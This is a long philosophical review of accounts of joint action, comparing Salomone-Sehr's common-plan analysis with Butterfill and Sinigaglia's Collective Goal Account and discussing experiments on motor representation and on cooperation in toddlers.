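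*Cooperation* also offers a case without a boss. Dominique wants to practise coaching, so when she sees a friend on a climbing wall, she starts telling him which holds to grab. He would rather be alone, but he follows her instructions so as not to upset her. At one point she names holds she thinks he can't reach, to draw his attention to others nearby, but he stretches and grabs the ones she named because he wants a hard workout. Their intentions differ even about which holds he should grab, yet Salomone-Sehr thinks they are cooperating, since they play the parts of teacher and student in a lesson. This is less convincing than the ballet, because the climber may only be humouring her.

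### Conforming to a plan because of the plan

According to Salomone-Sehr, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and that plan helps explain why they jointly conform to it. He needs the second condition because a plan, in his sense, is only a description, and any set of actions that can all take place will fit some description. Someone could write a plan that covers a haircut in Oslo and a wedding in Lima, but it wouldn't explain why either happened.

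The plan also has to explain why, when one participant conforms to it, the others do too. Salomone-Sehr gives the example of two people who have no contact but each randomly form the intention that they both jump at the same time in accordance with a shared plan, and then both jump. The plan explains why each of them jumped, but nothing made it likely that if one conformed to it, the other would too. So on his analysis, they don't jump together.

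Salomone-Sehr thinks Ludwig's account gives the wrong answer here. Ludwig, who defends the Shared Intention Thesis, holds that people share an intention when each intends to contribute to their bringing something about according to a plan they share, and he doesn't require common knowledge. The jumpers seem to meet this condition, and they succeed in doing what they intend. But according to Salomone-Sehr, Ludwig also says that joint action takes genuine coordination, so he has his own reason to exclude them. He could do so by requiring that their intentions match for some reason other than luck.

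A plan doesn't have to be good. People often act together by doing their parts in a badly designed procedure, as long as they can follow it.

The passengers leaving a packed subway car show what goes into a plan, which Salomone-Sehr models as P = ⟨A, G, h⟩. Number the passengers 1 to *n*, starting at the door. Suppose that they could all get out safely at any speed between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second, provided that everyone kept to the same speed, and that after some bumping they settle on 0.3. One way of filling in their plan is as follows:

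- A, the set of actions, is {a₁, a₂, …, aₙ}, where aᵢ is passenger *i*'s moving towards the door at 0.3 metres per second.
- G, the set of purposes, contains everyone's getting off and nobody's colliding.
- h gives the dependencies. Each passenger has to match the people directly in front and behind, so h(a₂) = {a₁, a₃}, h(a₃) = {a₂, a₄}, and so on. At the ends of the line, h(a₁) = {a₂} and h(aₙ) = {aₙ₋₁}.

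If the passengers are 10 centimetres apart and one of them speeds up from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, she will walk into the person in front after one second. If she slows to 0.2, the person behind will walk into her just as quickly, so she has a reason to stay at 0.3. Her private plan to get off safely would have allowed 0.25 or 0.45 just as well. In a more complicated version, the car has several doors and the plan also assigns passengers to them.

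### Planners, stickers and a punishment

Shared intentions are one way people come to follow a common plan. Salomone-Sehr describes others that are less psychologically demanding. In the most familiar one, a planner works out the whole plan and gives each person a role. The participants may care about the plan as a whole, or they may intend only to play their roles.

The planner need not even assign roles. Some subway stations have footprint stickers on the floor, and if passengers follow them, the crowd keeps moving. Salomone-Sehr supposes that most people follow them mindlessly, intending at most to put their feet on the stickers. By doing so, they carry out a plan to prevent congestion, possibly without realising there is one.

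But a plan can cause people to do what it specifies without their carrying it out. Suppose a mother plans for her two children to clean their own rooms. Before she tells them, she mentions the plan to their father. He only half listens, but the talk of cleaning rooms gives him an idea, and he orders the teenager to clean his room as punishment for an earlier mess. The teenager's little sister copies everything he does, so she cleans hers. Both children do what their mother planned, and they wouldn't have done it if she hadn't planned it. Yet the teenager is carrying out his father's plan, and his sister is carrying out her own plan to copy him.

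Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right cause produces the right result in the wrong way. To exclude such cases, Salomone-Sehr adds two conditions. The plan must specify how it will get people to follow it, and it must then work in that way. The mother presumably meant to talk to her children, not for their father to overhear the word "cleaning" and think of a punishment. Salomone-Sehr doesn't think these conditions are too strict, because competent planners consider how to put their plans into effect.

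He also says that Shapiro's account can't exclude the case. This seems unfair to the version in *Massively Shared Agency*. That version requires the plan to be common knowledge, and neither child knows their mother has a plan. But Salomone-Sehr can't give this answer himself, because he wants to include passengers who follow the stickers without knowing why the stickers are there.

### Plans without planners

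The subway passengers have no planner and find their speed by trial and error. Salomone-Sehr compares this to natural selection. The passengers' attempts vary, the successful ones become the starting point for further attempts, and a rather unintelligent process produces a good solution.

He suggests that a similar process over a longer period could produce greeting rituals, an example he takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. People greet each other in various ways, and some of these spread because they are more enjoyable, easier to remember or easier to perform. The copying might run from pair to pair, as when each couple dancing the tango imitates the style of one other couple. Or people might adopt whatever greeting seems most common around them, so a greeting could spread without being better than its rivals. Once a greeting is established, others disapprove of anyone who departs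 from it, which gives people a reason to keep to it. Two colleagues who exchange the usual greeting in the lift are acting together on a plan that nobody designed.

Salomone-Sehr offers this account of greetings as speculation. People can also redesign a greeting deliberately, as they did during the Covid pandemic. But his claim requires only that some common plans could arise without a planner.

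The repair for deviant causal chains doesn't apply to these cases. Nobody has a view about how the passengers are supposed to come to adopt a speed of 0.3 metres per second, so events can't depart from an intended route. Salomone-Sehr still requires a tight link between the plan and people's conformity to it, but without a planner, his only explanation of the link is that departing from the plan has disadvantages.

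### Coerced and unknowing participants

If the participants need not intend the plan, they may follow it against their will. Bratman mentions British prisoners of war who build a bridge over the River Kwai under threat from Japanese troops. On Salomone-Sehr's analysis, the prisoners and the troops build it together, because the prisoners use their own agency to carry out the plan. But if a kidnapper ties a man up and drives him to New York in the trunk of a car, they don't go there together in the relevant sense, because the victim does nothing to make the journey happen.

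It sounds wrong to say that the prisoners cooperate with their captors, and *Cooperation* denies that they do. On its account, people cooperate when their activities interlock for a common purpose and nobody undermines another participant's agency, for instance by coercing or exploiting them. Even people who share an intention may not be cooperating in this sense. If a footballer threatens her teammate into letting her take most of the credit for a goal, the two may share the intention to score in that way, but they aren't cooperating. Ludwig uses the word more broadly, and thinks that people who help to carry a piano upstairs because someone has threatened to torture them are cooperating, though not voluntarily. This looks like a disagreement about the word "cooperate", since both philosophers accept that people can act jointly under coercion.

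A harder case is a participant who doesn't know about the others. Salomone-Sehr imagines a dancer so vain that she does her best only when she is alone on stage. The choreographer lies to her and arranges the stage so that she can't tell the other dancers are there. She thinks she is dancing a solo, while the audience sees a group piece. Salomone-Sehr is inclined to say that she dances together with the others, but he concedes that such cases are marginal.

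He also discusses a less extreme case that Ludwig gives in *Cooperation*. After an attack on their country, missile operators at separate sites follow a launch procedure that requires all of them. They can't communicate, and each has reason to doubt that the others are alive. If they have all survived and all do their parts, they launch the missile together, even though none of them is in a position to believe that they are doing so.

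The missile operator case shows that people can act together without knowing it, but it gives little support to the verdict about the dancer. Each operator knows the procedure and means to do his part in it, whereas the dancer doesn't know that she has a part. A record producer might plan a duet, record two singers separately, tell each that she is singing a solo, and mix the recordings. Both singers would conform to his plan, and the plan would explain why. But it seems more natural to say that the producer combined their singing than that they sang together. If so, conforming to a common plan because of the plan is not enough for joint action.

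Salomone-Sehr's analysis correctly implies that ordinary coffee drinkers are not acting together. They deplete the water supply between them, but no common plan explains why they all drink so much coffee. Suppose, though, that a coffee company designs an advertising campaign to get a million people to drink a second cup every morning, and it works as intended. The customers conform to the company's plan because of the plan, and in the way it specifies. If passengers who step on stickers are acting together, it is hard to see why these customers are not acting together too.

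Salomone-Sehr could accept that the customers are raising the company's sales together. A better reply might be to require that the participants' actions depend on each other. The stickers keep passengers out of each other's way, whereas one customer's purchase of a second cup of coffee doesn't have to fit in with anyone else's. The dependencies in h could express this difference, but his analysis as stated doesn't require any of them to hold between different people's actions.

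### Is a plan that nobody holds still a plan?

Since a plan is a description, it can exist without anyone having thought of it, much as there are possible recipes that nobody has written down. It is less clear whether such a plan can explain what people do. Salomone-Sehr accepts that when there is a planner, it is the planner's mental representation of the plan that causes people to act. But nobody on the subway needs to have such a representation. Each passenger moves at 0.3 metres per second because the people around her do. One could therefore say that their movements explain hers, and that the "plan" merely summarises the pattern, which game theorists would call a Nash equilibrium.

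Salomone-Sehr sees nothing mysterious here, because departing from the speed the plan prescribes would lead to collisions. This is a reasonable account of why the pattern lasts, but it doesn't show that calling the pattern a plan adds anything to the explanation.

Shapiro avoids the problem by requiring that somebody design the plan for the group. Men who take off their hats in church follow the same rule, but he thinks they don't normally share it and aren't showing respect collectively, whereas the members of a chorus line who take off their hats on cue are doing something together. Salomone-Sehr's analysis has difficulty drawing this contrast if the custom of taking off hats spread the way he describes for greetings.

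If participants need not intend the common plan, shared agency may have to include a great many conventions. Ludwig discusses Lewis's example of a telephone call that drops. If both people call back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. Each gets a payoff of 1 if exactly one of them calls, and 0 otherwise. Suppose people fall into the habit that the original caller calls back. Anyone who alone departs from the habit gets 0 instead of 1, so the habit sustains itself. Ludwig denies that this is enough for cooperation. Two people could make a hollandaise sauce, one pouring the butter while the other stirs, even though each was merely taking advantage of what the other was doing, as she might with a machine. He thinks they cooperate only if they share an intention.

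Salomone-Sehr can't draw the line there, but he doesn't count every stable pattern. In *Cooperation*, he says that a pattern may last because people would be worse off if they departed from it, but that activities are coordinated only if they interlock for a common purpose. Two boxers in a clinch adjust closely to each other, but each is trying to frustrate the other, so they don't qualify. The people on the telephone do seem to have a common purpose, to resume their conversation. So do commuters who avoid each other in a crowded station, and *Cooperation* says explicitly that they cooperate if nobody undermines anyone's agency. By the same reasoning, all the drivers in a country who keep to the right are avoiding head-on collisions together.

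Markets are a less clear case. Each trader wants to get the better of the others, much as the boxers do. But Salomone-Sehr allows that activities can have a common purpose that no participant intends, as when staggered shifts serve to increase profit. If markets serve to match buyers with sellers, that may be the traders' common purpose. To exclude markets, he would have to say more about where a purpose comes from when nobody intends it. He could appeal to a history of selection, as he does for greetings, but many trading practices may have such a history too.

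The Hawk-Dove game, in which Ann demands everything and Bob backs down, raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Neither gains by departing from this pattern, and it has the obvious purpose of preventing a fight. Yet Gold and Sugden use it as an example of something two people hardly do together.

Salomone-Sehr would probably say that Ann and Bob avoid a fight together. He thinks that a wife who does most of the housework while her husband pursues a career may be carrying out a common plan with him, even if she never chose it, and that such roles may have evolved partly because they coordinate people. He considers it an advantage that his analysis can describe oppressive arrangements as things people do together. Others will think that Ann is simply exploiting a pattern that Bob can't risk breaking, and that an account that treats them as acting together no longer distinguishes companions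 from strangers.

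## A collective goal without a plan, and how movements are coordinated

Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that people act jointly when their actions have a collective goal. Their account leaves out plans, intentions, desires and all other mental states, so it avoids the awkwardness of explaining what people do by a plan that nobody has in mind.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia begin with one person acting alone. They ask what makes something an intentional action, rather than something that just happens to a person, and which mental states cause intentional actions. Many philosophers answer both questions at once by saying that intentional actions are those caused in the right way by beliefs, desires or intentions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call this kind of answer *mechanistically committed*. A *mechanistically neutral* answer to the first question, which leaves the second open, might be that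 people act intentionally when they act because they have certain reasons for bringing something about.

Most theories of joint action are mechanistically committed, since they distinguish companions from strangers by their mental states. Butterfill and Sinigaglia want a neutral definition that doesn't require shared intentions, though they accept that shared intentions might turn out to underlie every joint action.

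### What makes an outcome the goal of an action

An intention to bake bread gives a baker's actions a goal because it coordinates the measuring, mixing and kneading in a way that would normally produce bread. Butterfill and Sinigaglia think other things can play the same role, including habits, biological functions and features of the surroundings. On their view, an action is directed to an outcome when some state, structure or situation helps coordinate the agent's actions in a way that would normally bring that outcome about. The word "normally" allows for failure, so the goal of the kneading was still to make bread even if the loaf doesn't rise.

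Their example of a goal without a known mental state is ants that farm fungus. The ants chew up plant material, mix it with their droppings and seed it with fungus, and they protect the crop from parasites. Biologists mostly worked out what these actions were for without knowing what makes them serve that purpose. Knowing the goal can also help researchers find the mechanism. For instance, once they knew that certain movements of a spider were hunting, they could discover that it uses information about the route to its prey that it can no longer see.

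Butterfill and Sinigaglia attribute goals to actions, not to agents, so someone who doubts that an ant can have a goal can still accept that its actions have one.

### What makes a goal collective

Someone who wants to block a drain might cover it with a metal sheet and, when that fails, pour in cement powder. Each of these actions has the goal of blocking the drain. Someone else might drop in one cigarette butt a day, intending the butts to block the drain together rather than individually. Two people could also drop in the butts between them, and a blocked drain would then be a collective goal of their actions.

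A goal is collective only if some state, structure or situation helps to coordinate *all* the agents' actions in a way that would normally bring the outcome about. Scent marks and other signals might do this for ants and bees, and a shared intention or something simpler might do it for people. According to the *Collective Goal Account*, agents act jointly when their actions have a collective goal, and otherwise they act in parallel.

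The account gives the expected result for two people who walk to a metro station together, because their walk succeeds only if both of them arrive. If two strangers merely happened to be walking side by side, one could fall down a hole and the other's walk would still succeed. But a simpler account, on which only the companions' actions all aim at one outcome, would distinguish these cases equally well. Butterfill and Sinigaglia therefore need a case in which people's actions aim at a single outcome but not collectively.

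Suppose two villages lie on opposite sides of a mountain, and the people in each don't know the other exists. A hunter sets out from each village after the same bear. They both see it at the same moment and shoot. Neither wound would have been fatal alone, but together the wounds kill the bear. Now suppose two friends from a city go hunting together. They hide in a tree, both shoot when a bear appears, and again it takes both wounds to kill it.

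All four hunters aim at the death of a bear, and in each case it is the same bear. Nothing coordinates the villagers' actions, so killing the bear is a goal of each villager's actions but not a collective goal. It is a collective goal for the friends because their actions are coordinated in a way that would normally get a bear killed.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia report that some people think the villagers are acting jointly just as much as the friends are, while others may think that even the friends need more than a collective goal to act jointly.

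Someone might count the villagers as acting together by following the philosopher Sara Rachel Chant, who has written about unintentional collective action. As Salomone-Sehr describes her view, people act collectively when they cause an outcome and their individual contributions to it can't be separated. The bear's death seems to be such an outcome, although neither villager meant to kill the bear with anyone's help. Salomone-Sehr objects that this confuses acting together with causing something together, but he allows that Chant may have been trying to describe something different.

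### Looking for mechanisms instead of better examples

Butterfill and Sinigaglia doubt that more examples would resolve the disagreement. They suggest starting with any neutral account that might plausibly capture typical cases of joint action, then finding out which states or processes give real agents the features it describes. If no states or processes do, the account can be dropped. If the same processes produce the features that two accounts describe, the accounts are probably parts of a larger one. If the processes are distinct, each account may capture a different way of acting together. Psychologists took a similar approach to memory and found that different aspects of it depend on separate systems.

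This could also change the dispute between Gilbert and Bratman. In neutral terms, Gilbert's account might be that people act jointly when a joint commitment guides their actions towards an outcome. Bratman's might be that they do so when something coordinates their planning and bargaining as well as their actions. These accounts don't conflict unless we have some further reason to think only one can be right. If people can't coordinate their plans without making joint commitments, the two accounts could be combined.

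The proposal still relies partly on intuitions. To find the mechanisms of joint action, researchers have to compare people acting jointly with people acting in parallel, so they need some way to tell the two apart. Finding a distinct mechanism also isn't enough to show that people are acting together, since a distinct mechanism may also make strangers fall into step.

### Missing ingredients, extra cases and fainting climbers

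An obvious objection is that the Collective Goal Account leaves out something essential, such as cooperation, which Searle emphasises, or commitment, which Gilbert emphasises. Butterfill and Sinigaglia would apply the same test. If the same processes make people cooperate and give their actions collective goals, the account should be revised to include cooperation. If the processes are separate, the objector needs another reason to call cooperation essential. Nobody yet knows which is true, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia don't claim that their account is correct.

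The account also seems to include too much, since it covers ant colonies as well as two friends on a walk, and few philosophers set out to explain what these have in common. Butterfill and Sinigaglia can reply that acting jointly need not be *intentional*. Roughly, they think it is intentional when people act because they have certain reasons for bringing about an outcome as a collective goal. Ants presumably don't have such reasons. Salomone-Sehr's vain dancers may not have them either, because each dances for attention, although the choreographer has given their actions a collective goal. One could then say that the dancers act jointly, but that their acting jointly is not intentional.

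This helps less with conventions. Like Salomone-Sehr's analysis, the account seems to imply that all drivers in a country who keep to the right are acting jointly. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call their account at best an incomplete first draft, and perhaps in a later draft they would say more about what counts as coordination.

Others think that joint action doesn't require even a collective goal. *Joint Action without Joint Intention (or Goal)*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that when two people paint a house together, each plays a part in the painting and is disposed to help the other in enough ways, and not only for her own benefit. One might let the other use her paint, for example. On this view cooperation is a matter of degree, and a spontaneous walk can be somewhat cooperative. It isn't clear that the proposal avoids relying on goals, however, because it assumes the two people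 are doing something, such as painting a house, and that already seems to specify an outcome.

Salomone-Sehr thinks the Collective Goal Account may also be vulnerable to deviant causal chains, because it requires only that something play *a* role in coordinating people's actions. In his example, two children clean their rooms only because their father half heard their mother's plan, so the plan played some role in what both children did. But a half-heard conversation wouldn't normally get two bedrooms cleaned, so the word "normally" may exclude this case.

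*Joint Guidance*, a paper on control in joint action, describes two climbers, Alice and Bob, who have linked their harnesses and agreed to lean back over a cliff on the count of three. At "three" both faint from nerves, slump backwards into exactly the right position, and descend in perfect synchrony, just as they had planned. Their intention caused the descent, but neither controlled it. The paper concludes that acting together requires a capacity to guide a joint action while it is happening. This capacity consists of representing one another's tasks and having a sense of commitment.

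The climbers are a problem for theories that require only that a shared intention cause the behaviour, but not for the Collective Goal Account, which applies only to actions, because fainting isn't an action. But the paper also argues that partners have to adjust to each other as they act, so it isn't enough for each person to control her own movements. The Collective Goal Account requires coordination without explaining how people achieve it.

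### Is a goal only a very sketchy plan?

Salomone-Sehr counts a bare goal as a very sketchy plan, so he thinks that whenever people's actions have a collective goal, they also conform to a common plan that helps explain why they all conform to it. He thinks the reverse holds too, so the two accounts should agree about nearly every case. They agree about the bear hunts, for example. Both villagers follow the plan "kill the bear", but nothing explains why one follows it when the other does.

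They differ about ants mainly because Salomone-Sehr has a narrower topic, activities that are intentional under some description, and he doubts that other animals are capable of those. He suggests that a similar analysis could cover honeybees if it referred to a "behavioural plan" instead of a plan of action.

Their explanations also differ. Butterfill and Sinigaglia can say that the situation itself coordinates the passengers on the crowded subway, without appealing to a plan that nobody holds. This gives their account an advantage in cases without a planner. But Salomone-Sehr points out that "coordination" is a rather vague notion, and his analysis doesn't rely on it.

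The remaining dispute is largely about how detailed a plan has to be. If a bare goal counts as a plan, then joint action with a collective goal always involves a common plan, but this tells us little, because such a plan doesn't specify who does what. If a plan has to include something about how people's actions fit together, the two friends might lack one, because they could set off after the bear without having thought about where to wait or who should shoot.

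### Drawing lines while a partner draws circles

If no plan coordinates people's actions, something else has to, and one candidate is *motor representation*. When someone reaches for a cup, her motor system represents the outcome, a grasp of the cup, and this representation triggers the processes that prepare and control her movements. If the motor system could also represent an outcome that two people bring about between them, each person would prepare to some extent for the other's movements as well as her own, without needing to think about the other's intentions.

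Della Gatta, Garbarini and colleagues, including Butterfill and Sinigaglia, tested this idea in *Drawn Together* (2017) using a well-known effect. If a person keeps drawing straight lines with one hand while drawing circles with the other, the lines start to bulge into ovals. Merely watching someone else draw circles doesn't usually have this effect. The researchers wanted to know whether the lines would also bulge if the circles were a partner's contribution to a joint action.

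The researchers recruited 36 students at the University of Milan, who first drew with both hands. Each student then drew with only the right hand while a screen showed what the researchers' assistant was drawing. The researchers told 18 students simply to watch the screen and draw. They told the other 18 that they and the assistant, Gabriele, were old friends with the collective goal of drawing lines and circles together to produce a single design. The researchers scored each line from 0 for perfectly straight to 100 for circular.

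| Who drew the other shape | Average score of the student's lines when the other shape was a line | Average score when it was a circle |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own left hand | 4.29 | 17.10 |
| Gabriele, with instructions to draw together | 4.12 | 4.57 |
| The assistant, with no such instructions | 3.94 | 3.96 |

Gabriele's circles made the students' lines rounder only when the students were told to draw together. The increase was statistically reliable but very small, less than a twentieth of the effect of the student's own left hand. The students' circles showed no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that this is because circles vary much more from one attempt to the next, which could hide a small difference.

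Della Gatta and colleagues argue that attention is unlikely to explain the whole result, because they told both groups to watch the other drawing. They also found that the students who were drawing together kept no closer to the assistant's rhythm than the others. But the instructions differed in more than the goal, since only one group heard that they were drawing with an old friend. Imagining a friend might have affected how they responded to his movements. A third group that heard about the friendship but not the goal would have made the result easier to interpret.

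Studies of pianists also suggest that people keep track of what they and a partner produce together. Loehr and colleagues (2013), cited by Della Gatta and colleagues, found that pianists playing chords together distinguish errors that affect only one person's part from errors that spoil the harmony. But earlier studies of this kind compared people acting together with people acting alone, while the drawing experiment compared joint action with parallel action, the comparison philosophers care about.

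### More interference, less interference or no change

In the drawing experiment, a collective goal made a partner's movements more disruptive, but other studies have found the reverse. Clarke, McEllin and colleagues (2019) report in *Joint action goals reduce visuomotor interference effects from a partner's incongruent actions* that people are less disturbed by a partner's different movements when the two share a goal. In an experiment by Sacheli and colleagues, people took turns with a virtual partner to play a melody, and the usual interference disappeared when they had a joint goal.

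These results might be compatible. Gabriele's circle was part of the design, so a student who represented the design had to represent the circle. In the melody task, the partner's movement mattered only for the note it produced, so people may have been able to ignore the movement. But if both more and less interference can count as evidence that people represent a collective goal, researchers need to say in advance which they expect.

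A larger study found no change. Marschner, Knoblich and Dignath (2026), in *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?*, ran two online experiments with 192 and 188 people. In the first, a virtual partner chose the higher or lower of two playing cards, and the participant then chose one of two others. Some participants followed an individual rule, either always matching the partner's choice of higher or lower or always doing the opposite. Others had to complete a rising or falling sequence with the partner's card. The two kinds of instruction led to the same choices, but only the second described a joint outcome. The second experiment used lines of different heights instead of cards.

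People were faster when they had to make the same kind of choice as their partner than when they had to make the opposite choice. The averages were 1,008 and 1,156 milliseconds in the first experiment, and 803 and 942 in the second. If the joint goal had led people to treat the two choices as parts of a whole, this gap should have been smaller for those completing a sequence, but neither experiment showed a reliable difference in its size.

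Marschner and colleagues note that the virtual partner never had to adapt to the participant, which may have made it hard for participants to feel that they were acting together with it. Participants may also have ignored the sequence and used the easier rule of matching or mismatching. If so, telling people that they have a joint goal doesn't guarantee that they will represent one, which is a problem for any experiment that uses instructions to create joint action.

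Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich (2026), in *Representing relations between individual contributions*, studied pairs of people sitting side by side. Each person had to turn a block left or right so that the two blocks formed a pattern. Before the pattern appeared, one cue sometimes showed whether they would have to turn their blocks the same way or opposite ways. Another cue showed each person their own move, their partner's move or neither.

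In the first experiment, with 24 people, knowing how the two moves were related helped most when people also knew their partner's move. Their average score, which combined speed and errors, improved from 596 to 486 milliseconds. For example, if Ann knows that Bob will turn his block left and that they have to turn the same way, she can work out her own move. Knowing this relation didn't help people who already knew their own move.

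When they knew neither move, the score still improved slightly, from 640 to 611. Knowing that the moves will be the same doesn't tell Ann which way to turn, but it reduces the possible combinations from four to two. So people seem to represent something about the pair of actions even when they can't yet work out their own part from it. A second experiment with another 24 people found that this information also helped when the cues about individual moves were right only 75% of the time. Friebe and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and calculate that they would have needed about 52 people to detect medium-sized interactions between the cues.

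### How little partners need to represent

These results suggest that people sometimes represent how their contributions fit together and sometimes don't. In *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action* (2010), Vesper and colleagues asked how little an individual needs for joint action. According to Marschner and colleagues, the proposal is that she has to represent the joint goal and her own task, and be aware that she can't achieve the goal alone. Someone helping to load a table into a van, for example, needs to represent the goal of getting it in and her own lifting, and to realise that she can't load it by herself. She doesn't need a detailed representation of what her partner will do.

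The architecture also includes processes for monitoring the action and predicting what will happen next, as well as ways of making coordination easier, such as moving predictably. In a 2015 experiment by Richardson and colleagues, pairs had to move objects on a screen back and forth along crossing paths without a collision. If both partners had moved in a straight line and in time with each other, the objects would have hit each other. In nearly every pair, one partner kept to a straight path and the other curved around it. The straight path may have helped by giving the other partner something steady to adjust to.

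People also coordinate when they don't mean to. Two people in rocking chairs may start to rock in time, and della Gatta and colleagues cite work by Issartel and colleagues (2007) in which people fell into a common rhythm even while trying not to. In the drawing experiment, a student who had no instructions to draw together later reported trying not to follow the assistant's rhythm but ending up at the same tempo.

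This kind of synchrony can help people walk or dance together, but strangers fall into it too, so it doesn't distinguish them from people acting together. It also doesn't seem to have a goal. The Collective Goal Account gives no reason to say that two people in rocking chairs are acting jointly unless rocking in time normally helps bring about some further outcome that explains why it happens.

### Joint action without shared intention, or its execution?

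None of these experiments shows that people can act together without a shared intention. In the drawing experiment, the researchers told students to draw together with Gabriele, and the students probably intended to do so before they drew anything. Bratman could therefore say that motor representation is part of how people carry out a shared intention, just as one person's motor system carries out her intention to pick up a cup.

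The instructions could have led the students and Gabriele to share an intention, so the experiment can't show that a shared intention is unnecessary. It also doesn't show that they had one. Gabriele was working for the researchers, who didn't check whether his intentions and the students' interlocked in the way Bratman describes.

Unintended synchrony has the opposite limitation, since people fall into it without instruction or intention but it has no obvious goal. Better evidence against the Shared Intention Thesis would come from people who begin a joint task without instruction or agreement, such as two strangers who each start to push the same fallen branch off a path. If their movements showed that each was preparing for the other's contribution, the case for joint action without shared intention would be stronger. A defender of the thesis could still say that the strangers had formed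 a shared intention on the spot, but would need evidence for this besides their working together.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia don't need such a result, because they claim only that a definition of acting jointly can leave mental states out. For them, the drawing experiment matters because it suggests one way actions can come to have a collective goal. Scent marks and shared intentions may be others. The evidence is limited, consisting largely of one small effect and related studies with mixed results.

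Motor representation also has a limited range. Della Gatta and colleagues note that the motor system can't represent goals such as meeting at an airport or celebrating a birthday. Motor representation may help two people carry in a birthday cake together, but it can't explain how they agree on a date for the party.

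## Joint action in young children and other animals

Together, toddlers tidy up toys, bounce a ball on a trampoline and pretend to row a boat. They plan very little and know less than adults about other people's minds, so they are a better test of the Shared Intention Thesis than students told to draw with a friend.

Tollefsen (2005), in *Let's pretend! Children and joint action*, argued that standard accounts of shared intention wrongly exclude young children, who act jointly but lack the robust theory of mind these accounts require. She proposed revising Bratman's analysis to require only abilities young children have, such as joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and are both aware of doing so.

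### The developmental argument

Butterfill starts from a claim that several psychologists make. Children begin to act jointly at around their first birthday, and this helps them learn to think about beliefs, desires and intentions. He argues that the following claims can't all be true:

- Joint action fosters an understanding of minds.
- All joint action involves shared intention.
- One function of shared intention is to coordinate people's plans.

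Coordinating plans with someone generally means keeping track of what they intend. So if the last two claims were true, children would have to understand intentions before they could act with anyone. In that case, the first claim could hardly be true. The argument is about the order in which these abilities develop, so the exact age at which children first understand intentions doesn't affect it.

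Bratman's conditions are only sufficient for shared intention, so toddlers might share intentions in some simpler way. Butterfill thinks this objection works against Tollefsen, but he points out that any shared intention, whatever it consists of, still has to coordinate plans. Colleagues who always have lunch at the same time and place can coordinate their plans out of habit. Toddlers often do new things with unfamiliar partners, when they have no habits to rely on.

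This is a bigger problem for the Shared Intention Thesis than for Bratman, who isn't committed to the thesis. A defender of the thesis could keep it by giving up the claim about planning. Fiebich and Gallagher (2012), in *Joint attention in joint action*, hold that joint action always involves shared intention but doesn't always require participants to mesh their subplans. They count deliberately attending to something together as a basic joint action. They still require common knowledge of the goal, so a toddler would need at least a simple version of that.

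Others reply that toddlers understand more than Tollefsen thought. Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, argues that one-year-olds meet most of Bratman's requirements. Nine-month-olds are more patient with an adult who can't give them a toy than with one who won't. Twelve-month-olds point to a fallen object more often when the adult didn't see it fall. In a study by Moll and colleagues, an adult asked ambiguously for one of three objects, and 14-month-olds used what they had experienced with her to work out which one she meant.

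Carpenter accepts that this isn't common knowledge with all its layers. Understanding intentions as parts of plans also takes much more than knowing that someone wants a toy, and none of the infant studies tests for it. But if infants already understand a good deal about minds when they first act jointly, there is less of that understanding left for joint action to explain, and Butterfill's first claim is less secure.

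### Sharing a goal without sharing an intention

Butterfill's alternative is what he calls a *shared goal*. The name is a little misleading, because he uses it for a pattern of goals and expectations that coordinates people's actions. Suppose Amin and Bertram are getting a large barrel into a boat. They share this goal if:

- getting the barrel into the boat is a goal of each man's actions;
- each can pick out the other without relying on the description "whoever else is moving the barrel";
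- each expects the other to act towards this goal; and
- each expects the barrel to end up in the boat as a result of what they both do.

The condition about picking out the other person excludes someone in a crowded room who knows that exactly one other person means to move the table, but not who it is. She can't easily coordinate with that person.

These expectations concern what people's actions are directed to, not what people intend, and they don't have to be beliefs. Infants seem able to form them, judging by how long they look at actions that do or don't fit an apparent goal. On this account, people act jointly when acting sensibly on such expectations coordinates what they do.

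Expectations about acting together do not always explain what people do. If Hendrik threatens Arch into tidying away the toys, the threat explains what Arch does. If Ella and Cohen each badly want to wipe the table alone, they may sabotage each other even though each expects the other to wipe it too.

The account is more demanding than the Collective Goal Account that Butterfill later developed with Sinigaglia, which doesn't mention expectations. But it still covers some doubtful cases. Two drivers who meet in a narrow street may share the goal of avoiding a collision, even if one of them speeds up to frighten the other into braking. Butterfill accepts this result because he sees no principled way to separate trivial interactions from substantial ones, and he thinks it better to depart from intuition than to complicate an account meant to explain development.

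Story (2020) gives a harder case in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*. Aaron and Betsy, who are bitterly divorced, both attend their daughter's chess tournament so that she will feel supported. Each knows the other is coming but thinks the other doesn't know they are coming too. They sit far apart to avoid a quarrel, and their daughter sees them both and feels supported. Story says they meet Butterfill's conditions but aren't acting together. Butterfill could question whether they meet them, since each parent thinks coming alone would have been enough. Still, the case shows how little the expectations require of people's attitudes to each other.

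### When the adult stops playing

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, looked for signs that toddlers regard an activity as joint. They tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months on four tasks that take two people. In one task, one person had to push up a cylinder and hold it there while the other took out a toy. In another, two people made a wooden block jump on a small trampoline. Partway through some trials, the adult partner stopped for 15 seconds and just looked at the child.

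| What the child mainly did while the adult had stopped | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get the adult to start again | 22% | 38% |
| Waited, ready to continue | 26% | 22% |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29% | 22% |
| Left, or played with the equipment in some other way | 23% | 17% |

The differences between the age groups were not statistically reliable. Every child tried at least once to direct the adult's attention back to the task, for example by pointing at the cylinder or pushing a handle towards him. The older children used words more than twice as often as the younger ones.

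Warneken and colleagues conclude that the children had formed a joint goal with the adult and understood that there were two roles. They argue that the children weren't simply imitating. In one game, the adult held a can under one of two tubes, and the child had to send a block down that tube. The 24-month-olds usually chose the right tube, but the 18-month-olds did no better than chance. The children also seemed to enjoy the cooperation itself, since 30 of the 32 tried to put a toy back after getting it out.

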